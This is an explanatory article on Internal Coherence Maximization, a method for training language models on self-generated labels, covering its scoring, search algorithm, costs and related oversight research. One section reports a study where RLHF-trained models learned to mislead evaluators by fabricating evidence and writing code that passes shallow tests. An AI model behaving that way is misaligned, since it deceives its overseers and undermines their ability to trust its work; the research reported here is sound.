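# Unsupervised elicitation by internal coherence maximization

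## Training a model without outside labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) is a method for training a language model on labels that the model produces itself. A label is a short verdict on a piece of text, such as True or False for a factual claim. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Given a collection of unlabelled items, ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label well from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The model then trains on that set. No annotator or stronger model supplies any answers, but Wen, Ankner and colleagues say in a blog summary that the method still needs human input such as a task description or a constitution (a list of principles for the model's conduct).

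### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This training does not require the model to be useful. According to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a base model may respond to a question by repeating it, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering in a form that people find unhelpful.

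Developers use human judgement to turn base models into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its base model GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning means further training of a model's weights on labelled examples. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt by predicting what the contractors would prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175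 billion.

An example from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) will illustrate the remaining terms. The dataset has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In ICM's version, one item pairs a question about which cities get less rainfall than Boston with the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles do. The text ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model has to add True or False.

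In zero-shot prompting, the model is given only this text, and its answer is whichever of the two words it assigns the higher probability. Few-shot prompting puts other labelled claims before the text, so that the model can infer what kind of verdict the task calls for. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on the same claims would change them.

Both Californian cities are much drier than Boston, so the correct label is True. A golden label is the benchmark's reference label, which researchers treat as correct. A human label is what one annotator wrote, and an annotator who thinks of San Francisco as wet and foggy may well write False. The difference can be small, since golden labels can also come from people. In the ICM experiments on Alpaca, a dataset of paired assistant responses, the golden test label is the majority vote of four people, while each human label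 used for training comes from one person. Reward modelling also fits the True/False format, since the claim to be labelled in Alpaca is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

### When people cannot judge the answers

The recipe depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) warn that when people cannot do this, a model trained to imitate them may reproduce their errors, and a model trained to get high ratings may produce errors that the raters don't notice.

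TruthfulQA was an early test of how often language models repeat human errors they learned by imitation. The best model that Lin, Hilton and Evans tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models of that time were generally the least truthful. They attributed this to larger models being better at imitating web text, including the misconceptions in it.

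Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether models learn to pursue ratings rather than correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. They then paid people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on the programming task and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the questions, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also made more errors; with a reward model built for the question task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The models had learned to cherry-pick or fabricate supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed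 the simple tests evaluators tend to run.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small, the judges were rushed, and the reward in the programming task was a stand-in for human judgement (passing the two simplest tests). The mechanism is more general. A reward model trained on human verdicts learns to overlook the errors that people miss, and reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that contain them. More capable models make this worse, because people can check less of their work.

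### Eliciting instead of teaching

In the ICM paper, Wen and colleagues assume that base models have already learned rich representations of concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so training only has to elicit them, that is, get the model to use knowledge or skill it already has. Unsupervised elicitation does this with no outside labels for the task. If a base model had no notion of whether a claim is true, someone would have to teach it, and the teacher's errors would matter a great deal.

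The paper cites four main pieces of evidence for such latent capability, and they are not equally strong.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid derivation for 24 out of 25.

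Researchers dispute whether this makes the base model a ceiling. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over their starting models, some of which had already had assistant training. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, their procedure also taught the models directly, by including a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of the model's ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning can build reasoning paths absent from the base model by making the model better at solvable sub-tasks. The dispute has limited bearing on ICM, because pass@k measures whether a model can produce a right answer among many attempts, while ICM needs the model to recognise one. With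 only two possible labels, two different guesses always include the right one, so producing it does not show that the model can recognise it.

Lin and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write answers and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three choices at 92.2%. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings, connecting words and safety disclaimers. This is good evidence that chat training leaves most of a model's factual knowledge unchanged, but weaker evidence that it leaves the model's judgements unchanged, since a single different token can reverse a verdict.

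Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained small classifiers to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answer was correct, using the model's hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). The best results were above 0.9 on competition mathematics, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the same technique did much worse on a comparable model without long reasoning training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning training strengthened the signal. If so, the result only weakly supports ICM's assumption about base models.

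The closest match is an older study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues worked mainly with base models and asked them, among other things, to mark answers True or False. The probabilities were well calibrated, so roughly 70% of the answers that a model gave a 70% chance of being true were true. Accuracy and calibration both improved as the models became more capable. Models could also assess their own answers, and their probabilities were better calibrated when the prompt included labelled examples. A base model may therefore hold a usable judgement that a question without examples fails to bring out. But the labelled examples in that study were correct, and unsupervised elicitation has to do without correct labels.

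### Weak supervisors and strong models

Another response to the supervision problem is to train on flawed labels in the hope that the model won't reproduce their errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) considered a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code that no human can review. To simulate this, they had a small model label the data and fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels. The large model could learn to copy its supervisor, including its errors, or the labels could be enough to elicit a concept it already has, in which case it would do better than its supervisor.

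They measured the outcome as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with golden labels − weak supervisor's accuracy)

If a supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Adding a training term that favours confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. Training without that term worked particularly badly on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

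Like weak-to-strong generalization, ICM assumes that the strong model already has the concept, but it uses no weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak labels. The model therefore can't copy a supervisor's mistakes, but it has only the data and the task description to indicate which concept to look for. Burns and colleagues give a caution that applies to both approaches: base models learn from text full of human judgements, so human-level ability may be easier to draw out today than superhuman ability will be later.

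### Contrast-Consistent Search

The main forerunner of ICM, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), also uses no outside labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a way to find truth in a model's activations (also called hidden states). It relies on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a text share: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be.

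CCS starts by building contrast pairs. It takes a question, such as whether Los Angeles gets less rain than Boston, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions, and CCS records the hidden state at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state. A probe, here a linear function with its output squeezed between 0 and 1, then turns each state into a probability that the text is true, written p(yes) or p(no).

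No labels enter the training of the probe. It minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, which a probe can satisfy by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence term penalises that probe, but on its own it could be minimised by answering 0 to everything. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the sum of the two terms as a measure of incoherence plus a push towards decisiveness. A probe that gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" has a loss of 0 + 0.01, compared with 0 + 0.25 for the probe that always answers 0.5 and 1 + 0 for the one that always answers 0.

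A probe that gives 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" also has a loss of 0.01. Minimizing the loss can sort the statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true, because flipping every verdict leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the golden labels and reported the better one, which is a small use of labels at the evaluation stage. They also sketched a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false, and the group it falls into is the false one. This works only if the model handles such compound statements correctly.

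CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting adjusted to balance the two answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on golden labels. A search without labels could therefore find something that tracks truth, though the activations contained considerably more information about truth than CCS recovered. Later critics objected that features other than truth can also satisfy CCS's conditions.

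ICM adjusts the labels themselves, the words True and False attached to each claim, instead of training a probe on the model's activations. It scores the labels by the probability the model assigns to each one when the prompt shows the other claims with their labels. It still uses logical rules, but they play a supporting role. Because the base model has learned from text what True and False mean, its predictions can also favour one set of labels over the same set with True and False swapped, which the CCS loss could not do.

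A drawback of this change is that ICM relies on outputs the model learned by imitating people. Burns and colleagues saw that reliance as a limit of earlier consistency methods, and they wanted a method that would still work when a model's outputs are false. If a base model's predictions follow a popular misconception consistently enough, the labels that fit together best may be wrong.

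## How a set of labels is scored

ICM looks for labels that predict one another well and don't contradict one another. Its score has one part for each condition, called mutual predictability and logical consistency.

### Mutual predictability

Take the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston, and suppose its current label is True. To score this label, ICM builds a prompt from every other claim in the set, each followed by its own current label, and puts the rainfall claim at the end with its label missing. The base model then assigns a probability to the word True. ICM does the same for every claim, takes the logarithm of each probability and adds up the results:

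P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D₋ᵢ)

Here D is the full set of labelled examples. The text of example i is xᵢ, its current label is yᵢ, and D₋ᵢ is D without that example. p is the probability the base model assigns to the label, given the text and the other labelled examples, and Σᵢ is the sum over all examples.

The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so P(D) is never above 0, and values closer to 0 are better. With natural logarithms, a label with probability 0.9 adds −0.105 to P(D), one with probability 0.5 adds −0.693, and one with probability 0.01 adds −4.605. A single label at 0.01 therefore lowers P(D) about as much as 44 labels at 0.9. Because P(D) is a sum and not an average, it also falls as the set grows, so comparing two sets of labels directly makes sense only if they cover the same claims.

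P(D) is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognise from the examples and apply to a new claim. Wen and colleagues describe such labels as specifying a single coherent concept. ICM can't choose each label independently, because each one appears in the prompt for every other claim. Changing one label changes its own term in the sum and can change all the others.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, contrast P(D) with the joint probability of the labels, in which each label is predicted only from the ones before it. In P(D), labels 1 and 2 each help to predict the other. The paper mentions a similar debate in philosophy about whether beliefs may support one another. Some philosophers have criticised such mutual support as circular.

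The formula treats D as a set, but a prompt has to present the examples in some order, and that order can matter a lot. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. Reordering the four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Qiu and colleagues expect order to matter less when the examples are well mixed. Still, ICM's P(D) depends partly on an arbitrary order.

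### Logical consistency

The second part of the score counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The function c compares two labeled examples. For the score to work, it must return 1 if the labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. If 1 meant "consistent", I(D) would count the pairs that agree, and the overall score, which subtracts I(D), would reward contradictions. The paper's wording can suggest this opposite meaning, because Wen and colleagues call c a "logical consistency function" that checks whether two labels are consistent. One algorithm in the paper's appendix does use c this way, choosing the label with the highest c to restore consistency.

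The double sum includes every pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i), so each contradictory pair adds 2 to I(D).

In the mathematics task, each item is a proposed solution to a problem, and the rule is that two solutions to the same problem cannot both be True if their final answers differ. In comparison tasks such as Alpaca, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues describe a rule similar to the one for mathematics: two different answers to a question cannot both be correct. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues write in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the rule Wen and colleagues applied in practice used the golden labels.

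To apply the rules for mathematics and comparisons, someone has to know which items belong together and, for mathematics, each solution's final answer, but not which answer is right. The rules have no effect on items that stand alone, so a comparison dataset has to include each pair in both orders for its rule to work. Wen and colleagues chose such general rules because working out finer logical relations between examples is difficult.

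The overall score combines the two parts:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The number α sets how much predictability counts compared with contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 for every dataset and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. They found that a large α usually gave better labels but could make the search reject too many new labels. They chose the value by the speed of the search, without using validation data.

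At α = 50, a contradiction lowers the score only slightly. Removing one contradictory pair raises the score by 2 points, as much as raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to about 0.94.

### Giving every claim the same label

A useless set of labels can score well on mutual predictability alone. If every example in the prompt is labelled True, the model will tend to assign a high probability to True for the next claim too, almost regardless of its content. Each label is then easy to predict from the others, so P(D) rises even though the labels contain no information about the claims.

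Zhao and colleagues gave the first account of this tendency in GPT-3 and called it majority label bias. In a test of factual recall with four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. They also found that the model tended to repeat answers near the end of the prompt, a recency bias that could outweigh majority label bias. In one sentiment prompt, three positive examples were followed by a negative one, and the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. When every label in a set is the same, both biases favor that label, whatever the order of the examples.

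More recent models still show the bias, though perhaps not equally for both labels. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They changed only the mix of Yes and No verdicts in four examples. With three Yes verdicts out of four, the model accepted 86% of the answers on one dataset and 83% on the other. With balanced examples or three No verdicts, it accepted between 55% and 66%, close to the rate at which people accepted the same answers.

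This would make all-True a bigger risk for ICM than all-False, but the evidence is weak. Only one set of examples had a Yes majority, and that set also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test the relevant case, a prompt in which every verdict was No.

The consistency rules directly penalize labelling every example True. Doing so breaks the rule for every pair in a comparison dataset, and for every mathematics problem with at least two different proposed answers. Wen and colleagues found that without the rules, all examples got the same label almost every time on Alpaca, though rarely on TruthfulQA.

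A set of labels that are all False is harder to exclude. A rule that the two comparisons in a pair cannot both be True still allows both to be False. Shrivastava and colleagues prevent this in their own experiments by requiring exactly one True in each pair. They can't do the same in mathematics, because every proposed solution to a problem may be wrong. Their procedure labels all the solutions to a problem False if the model doesn't lean towards True on any of them. An all-False set of mathematics labels therefore has no contradictions, and only the model's ability to recognise correct solutions can lower its score.

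### A worked example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about which of two behaviours is more harmless. One pair compares honesty with lying, and the other compares writing correct code with hacking the tests (making code pass its tests without solving the problem). The claims can be put in this order:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
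3. Hacking the tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests.

The correct labels are False, True, False, True. The table compares them with three other sets. The probabilities are invented and, for simplicity, are the same for all four labels in a set.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label (invented) | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) at α = 50 | U(D) at α = 20 |
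|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True (correct) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 | −8.4 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 | −8.1 |
| True, False, True, False (reversed) | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 | −28.5 |
| False, True, True, False (mixed) | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 | −55.5 |

For the correct labels, P(D) is four times the logarithm of 0.9, or −0.42. Multiplying by 50 gives −21.1, which is the final score because there are no contradictions to subtract. Both pairs in the all-True set are contradictory, so I(D) is 4. But the set's labels are slightly easier to predict, so 50 × P(D) is −10.3 and the score is −10.3 − 4 = −14.3, higher than that of the correct labels.

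With these probabilities, the correct labels score higher only if α is below about 18.5, which is lower than any value Wen and colleagues report using. In general, if each correct label has probability r and each label in the all-True set has probability s, the all-True set scores higher when α × log(s/r) is greater than 1. At α = 50, this happens once s is about 2% higher than r. The number of pairs cancels out, so more data helps only if it changes the probabilities.

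This fits Wen and colleagues' report that simply maximizing U(D) still left "substantial label inconsistencies". ICM therefore also has a separate step that finds contradictory pairs and relabels them. When a set of labels has no contradictions, I(D) is 0 and the score is α times P(D). Among such sets, α doesn't affect which one scores highest, but it scales the gaps between their scores, which affects how readily the search accepts a worse set.

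The mixed labels show why ICM needs mutual predictability as well as rules. In this set, honesty is labeled more harmless than lying, but hacking the tests is labeled more harmless than writing correct code. No rule connects the two pairs, so this set is as consistent as the correct one. If exactly one claim in each pair must be True, two pairs allow four sets of labels, and a thousand pairs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰. ICM has to use mutual predictability to choose among them. The mixed set scores poorly because its examples don't fit a single idea of harmlessness, so they don't help the model predict the remaining label.

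### Reversed labels

The reversed set is wrong about every claim, but it follows a clear pattern and breaks no rule. Swapping True and False everywhere still leaves one True in each pair, so a reader who couldn't understand the claims would have no reason to prefer the correct labels, a problem CCS also had.

In ICM, the gap of about 50 points between the correct and reversed sets comes entirely from the meanings the model already associates with "more harmless" and "True". When the examples label lying as more harmless than honesty, those meanings conflict with the pattern in the prompt, so the reversed labels stay harder to predict. If the labels were arbitrary symbols that the task description didn't explain, there would be no such conflict, and the two sets could score about the same.

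The size of the gap depends on how strongly the examples override the model's prior knowledge. A model that learns readily from its prompt might treat True as meaning "less harmless" in this task and predict the reversed labels almost as well as the correct ones. Wen and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't a serious problem on TruthfulQA. When they started the search with entirely wrong labels, using Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy dropped only moderately. But the starting set was small, so the test shows that the search can recover from a few wrong labels and is weaker evidence about how a large set of entirely wrong labels would score.

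In mathematics, the rule that different answers cannot both be right can help to distinguish the correct labels from the reversed ones whenever a problem has two or more different wrong answers. Suppose three solutions give the answers 5, 6 and 7, and 5 is correct. Reversing the labels marks both 6 and 7 as True, which breaks the rule. The rule for comparisons can't distinguish correct labels from reversed ones.

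### Coherent mistakes

The score is best at detecting isolated errors. If most labels in a set follow a concept that the model understands, the other examples will make the right label for a clear case more probable than a wrong one. The score can therefore detect errors that a consistency rule can't, such as a wrong label on a claim that has no related claim to contradict.

Systematic errors are much harder to detect. Labels that follow popular misconceptions need not contradict one another, and U(D) would not reveal the mistake. The same is true of labels that follow some other property the model can easily recognise, such as how confident an answer sounds.

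An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how coherence can favour a property that has nothing to do with the task. In a procedure closely related to ICM, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, seeing its answers to the other questions each time. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis in spiritual language. The answers had become more alike, but the scientific ones were no better for it. Qiu and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which the effect was especially clear, and that two others gave less consistent results. ICM's labels can't drift in style because each must be either True or False, but they can still end up tracking the wrong property.

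Qiu and colleagues reject the objection that maximizing coherence will simply find any consistent set of falsehoods. They argue that a base model has learned from so much text that most false systems of belief conflict with something it learned and score poorly. Their argument requires the true answers, taken together, to fit the model's predictions better than a typical set of answers sampled from it, even if the model doesn't rank the true answer first on every question. They accept that when this condition fails, the process may settle on answers that are coherent but false. The condition is most likely to fail for widespread misconceptions.

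## How the search for labels works, and what it costs

U(D) scores one complete set of labels at a time. Wen and colleagues used 2,560 training examples for TruthfulQA, which have far too many possible sets of labels for ICM to score them all. They describe finding the best set as an integer programming problem (an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers) and consider it infeasible for datasets of a thousand to a million examples. ICM therefore starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, keeping the changes that raise the score and some that lower it. The final set should score well but isn't guaranteed to score highest.

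### Eight random labels

The search begins with K randomly chosen examples, each given a random label. Wen and colleagues recommend a small K, such as 8. On average, half of these labels are wrong, and with eight labels, about one in seven searches starts with at least six wrong. The random labels are still useful because they show the base model the format of the task.

With K = 0, the first labels come from zero-shot prompting. These prompts give the model too little context about the task, so its answers are close to random.

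Labelling the whole dataset at the start also worked badly in preliminary experiments, both with random labels and with zero-shot predictions. The search often got stuck, which Wen and colleagues attributed to noise in the starting labels. With 2,560 random labels, the model has to predict each label from 2,559 others, about half of them wrong. Correcting one label barely changes the prompt for the next, so the errors tend to persist. If the search starts with eight labels, the next one makes up a ninth of the total, and a few good labels can soon outnumber the bad ones.

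### Adding a label

After repairing any contradictions among the starting labels, the main procedure, Algorithm 1, repeats the following steps:

1. Draw an example from the dataset, whether or not it already has a label.
2. Show the base model all the other labelled examples and give the drawn example the label that the model finds most probable.
3. Repair any contradictions that the new label has caused.
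4. Calculate Δ, the score of the new set minus the score of the old one.
5. Keep the new set if Δ is above 0. If it is not, keep the new set with probability exp(Δ/T) and otherwise go back to the old one.

T is a number called the temperature, which falls as the search goes on.

The search can correct its earlier mistakes because the first step can draw an example that already has a label. If the growing set of examples has changed the model's prediction for that example, the search proposes the other label. Otherwise, the label stays the same.

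The draw favours unlabelled examples that a consistency rule connects to a labelled one, making them about 100 times more likely to come up. Suppose the search has labelled eight items from eight different pairs in Alpaca, whose training set has 2,048 items. If the set contains every pair in both orders, eight unlabelled items are the labelled pairs in reverse order. A uniform draw would pick one of these eight 0.4% of the time, and the extra weight raises this to 28%. This lets the rules take effect early, since a rule about two items has no effect until both have labels. The weighting also helps at the end, when a uniform draw would mostly pick items that already have labels.

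The second step always picks the more probable label. Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, also updates one variable given all the others, but it would draw the label at random according to its probability.

Algorithm 2 repairs contradictions between labels. Suppose the set wrongly labels a solution with the answer 6 as True, and the search now labels another solution to the same problem, with the answer 5, as True. The rule doesn't allow both to be True, which leaves three combinations: only the first is True, only the second is True, or neither is. Algorithm 2 calculates the score of the whole set under each combination and picks the one with the highest score. A new label may contradict several old ones, so Algorithm 2 repeats this for one contradictory pair after another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

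ICM makes the repair before deciding whether to keep the new set, so that an older label has a chance to change. If it scored the new label first, it might reject a correct label because a wrong one had entered the set earlier.

However, the repair can leave a contradiction in the set because Algorithm 2, as printed, adopts the best combination only if it scores higher than the contradictory labels did. Removing one contradictory pair gains 2 points, but at α = 50 a fall of more than 0.04 in P(D) outweighs that gain.

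### Accepting a lower score

The fifth step comes from simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, more often early in the search than later. A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck on a set of labels that no single change improves, even if a much better set were several changes away. For example, the first few labels might happen to mark confident-sounding answers as True. Correcting only one of them could lower the score, because the corrected label would be harder to predict from the others.

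Wen and colleagues set the temperature at iteration n with this rule:

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n))

The search starts at a temperature of 10, with a minimum of 0.01 and a cooling rate of 0.99. With natural logarithms, the temperature T is 10 at the first iteration, 1.80 at the hundredth and 1.14 at iteration 2,560. The table shows how likely the search is to accept a change that lowers the score by 1, 5 or 20 points.

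| Iteration | Temperature | Fall of 1 point | Fall of 5 points | Fall of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 0.57 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| 2,560 | 1.14 | 0.42 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

Most of the cooling happens in the first hundred iterations. After that the temperature falls very slowly, and it would take about 10⁴³⁸ iterations to reach the floor of 0.01. The search therefore never reaches a stage where it accepts only improvements. Even at iteration 2,560, it accepts a change that lowers the score by one point about 40% of the time.

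No search can reach this floor, which makes it an odd choice. The settings would make more sense under another common rule, which multiplies the temperature by the cooling rate at every iteration. With a rate of 0.99, the temperature would fall from 10 to 0.01 in about 690 iterations, after which the search would reject almost every change that lowered the score. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), which uses ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups, lists the same three values and calls 0.99 the "decay". That name suits the multiplying rule better but doesn't prove that the program used it.

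α also affects how strict the search is. Unless contradictions change, Δ is α times the change in P(D), so lowering α from 50 to 20 turns a fall of 5 points into a fall of 2. At iteration 2,560, that raises the chance of acceptance from 0.01 to 0.17. This is why Wen and colleagues could lower α when the search was rejecting too many labels.

Mahbub and colleagues used the same settings for all their models and datasets, but they warn that a very different subject might need new ones. Tuning an unsupervised method is awkward because there are no correct labels to show which settings work better. A user can observe the speed of the search without labels, but a faster search does not necessarily give better labels.

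ICM searches less widely than ordinary simulated annealing, which proposes random changes and so tries many unpromising options at a high temperature. ICM proposes only the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. A less probable label can enter the set only through a repair or as one of the random starting labels. Temperature therefore mostly affects which examples enter the set and when, and has less effect on which labels they get.

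### Sum or average

Because P(D) is a sum of log probabilities, it tends to fall with every label the search adds. At α = 50, a new label with probability 0.90 lowers the score by 5.3 points, so the total rises only if the new example makes the existing labels easier to predict by more than 5.3 points. If it has no effect on them, the search accepts the new label with probability 0.05 at iteration 100 and 0.01 at iteration 2,560. A label with probability 0.50 lowers the score by 34.7 points and has practically no chance of being accepted after the first few iterations.

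With a sum, ICM is very selective about new examples unless they help to predict the old ones, but with an average it would accept nearly all of them once the set is large. Suppose a set has 99 labels, each with probability 0.90, and the search adds one with probability 0.50 that doesn't affect the others. The average log probability falls by 0.006 and the score by 0.3 points, so at iteration 100 the search would accept this doubtful label 85% of the time.

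The choice also changes how much contradictions matter. In the earlier example of four claims about honesty and hacking tests, the all-True set scored higher than the correct labels at α = 50. With an average, the correct labels would score higher, at −5.3 compared with −6.6. Their advantage would grow with more pairs, because the number of contradictions increases with the size of the set while an average does not.

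The search speed that Wen and colleagues report fits an average somewhat better. The search took between 2.0 and 3.9 iterations per label, depending on the dataset. It would need far more if it rejected about 95% of labels that had probability 0.90, unless new examples regularly made the old labels easier to predict. This may well happen early in the search, since eight random labels give the model little information, and the speeds were measured on only 128 examples.

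The coherence scores that Mahbub and colleagues report don't match the printed formula. Their scores for three countries are between 99 and 150, while U(D) can never be above 0. The scores could be 50 times the average log-odds of the labels, where the log-odds of a label with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Scores of 100 to 150 would then correspond to average log-odds of 2 to 3, or probabilities of roughly 0.88 to 0.95. But a sum of log-odds without the factor of 50 could also fall in this range. So at least one implementation scores labels differently from the paper, though the reported scores aren't enough to tell whether it adds or averages the log-odds.

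### More labels than a prompt can hold

Calculating mutual predictability requires prompts that contain every labelled example except one. A model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, limits how many examples fit. When Wen and colleagues prompted a model with finished labels, they used as many examples as the context would hold, which was 160 for Alpaca. The Alpaca training set has 2,048 examples, so the last label would need a prompt with 2,047. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that Algorithm 1 needs all the labelled examples to fit in the context window, but they don't explain how their experiments met this condition.

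The search probably handled the data in batches. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who ran the released code but couldn't reproduce the published accuracy, mention a complete batch of 256 examples. The training sets of 2,048 and 2,560 examples would divide evenly into eight and ten such batches. But only 160 Alpaca examples fit in a prompt, so the search would still have to leave some labelled examples out of the prompt towards the end of each batch.

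If the search did treat batches separately, the labels in one batch never had to predict the labels in another. Each batch would start from its own random labels and could settle on a slightly different concept of helpfulness, or in a bad case on reversed labels, and the score would not reflect the conflict. Accuracy over the whole dataset would then depend on how reliably separate searches find the same concept.

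### The cost of rescoring

ICM appears to need little computation, at 2.0 iterations per label for Alpaca, 2.5 for TruthfulQA and 3.9 for mathematics. But these rates require Algorithm 1 to run for longer than printed, because the printed loop stops after as many iterations as there are examples. At 2.5 iterations per label, 2,560 labels take 6,400 iterations.

Wen and colleagues have called these figures both iterations and forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model over a prompt, and one iteration takes many. To score a set of m labels, the model must predict each label from the others, which takes m forward passes. When the search has labelled 200 examples, testing one more therefore takes about 200 passes. A repair takes more, because Algorithm 2 scores the whole set again for every combination of labels it considers.

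Over a search that ends with n labels, the labelled set contains about n/2 examples on average. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the search therefore needs at least n/2 forward passes per example, so the total grows with n². At two iterations per label, the total is about n², or roughly 65,000 passes for 256 examples and 4.2 million for 2,048. Splitting the 2,048 examples into eight separate batches of 256 reduces the total to about 520,000 and also saves space in the prompt.

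Prompts also get longer as the set grows. If the model processes every prompt from the beginning, doubling the number of examples multiplies the number of passes by four and the amount of text by eight. Storing intermediate results can save only some of this work, because each prompt leaves out a different example.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that the search took too much computation to be practical. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. They compared this with bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples in the next round's prompts. Bootstrapping never rescores the whole set, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of examples. It labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with up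 to 32.

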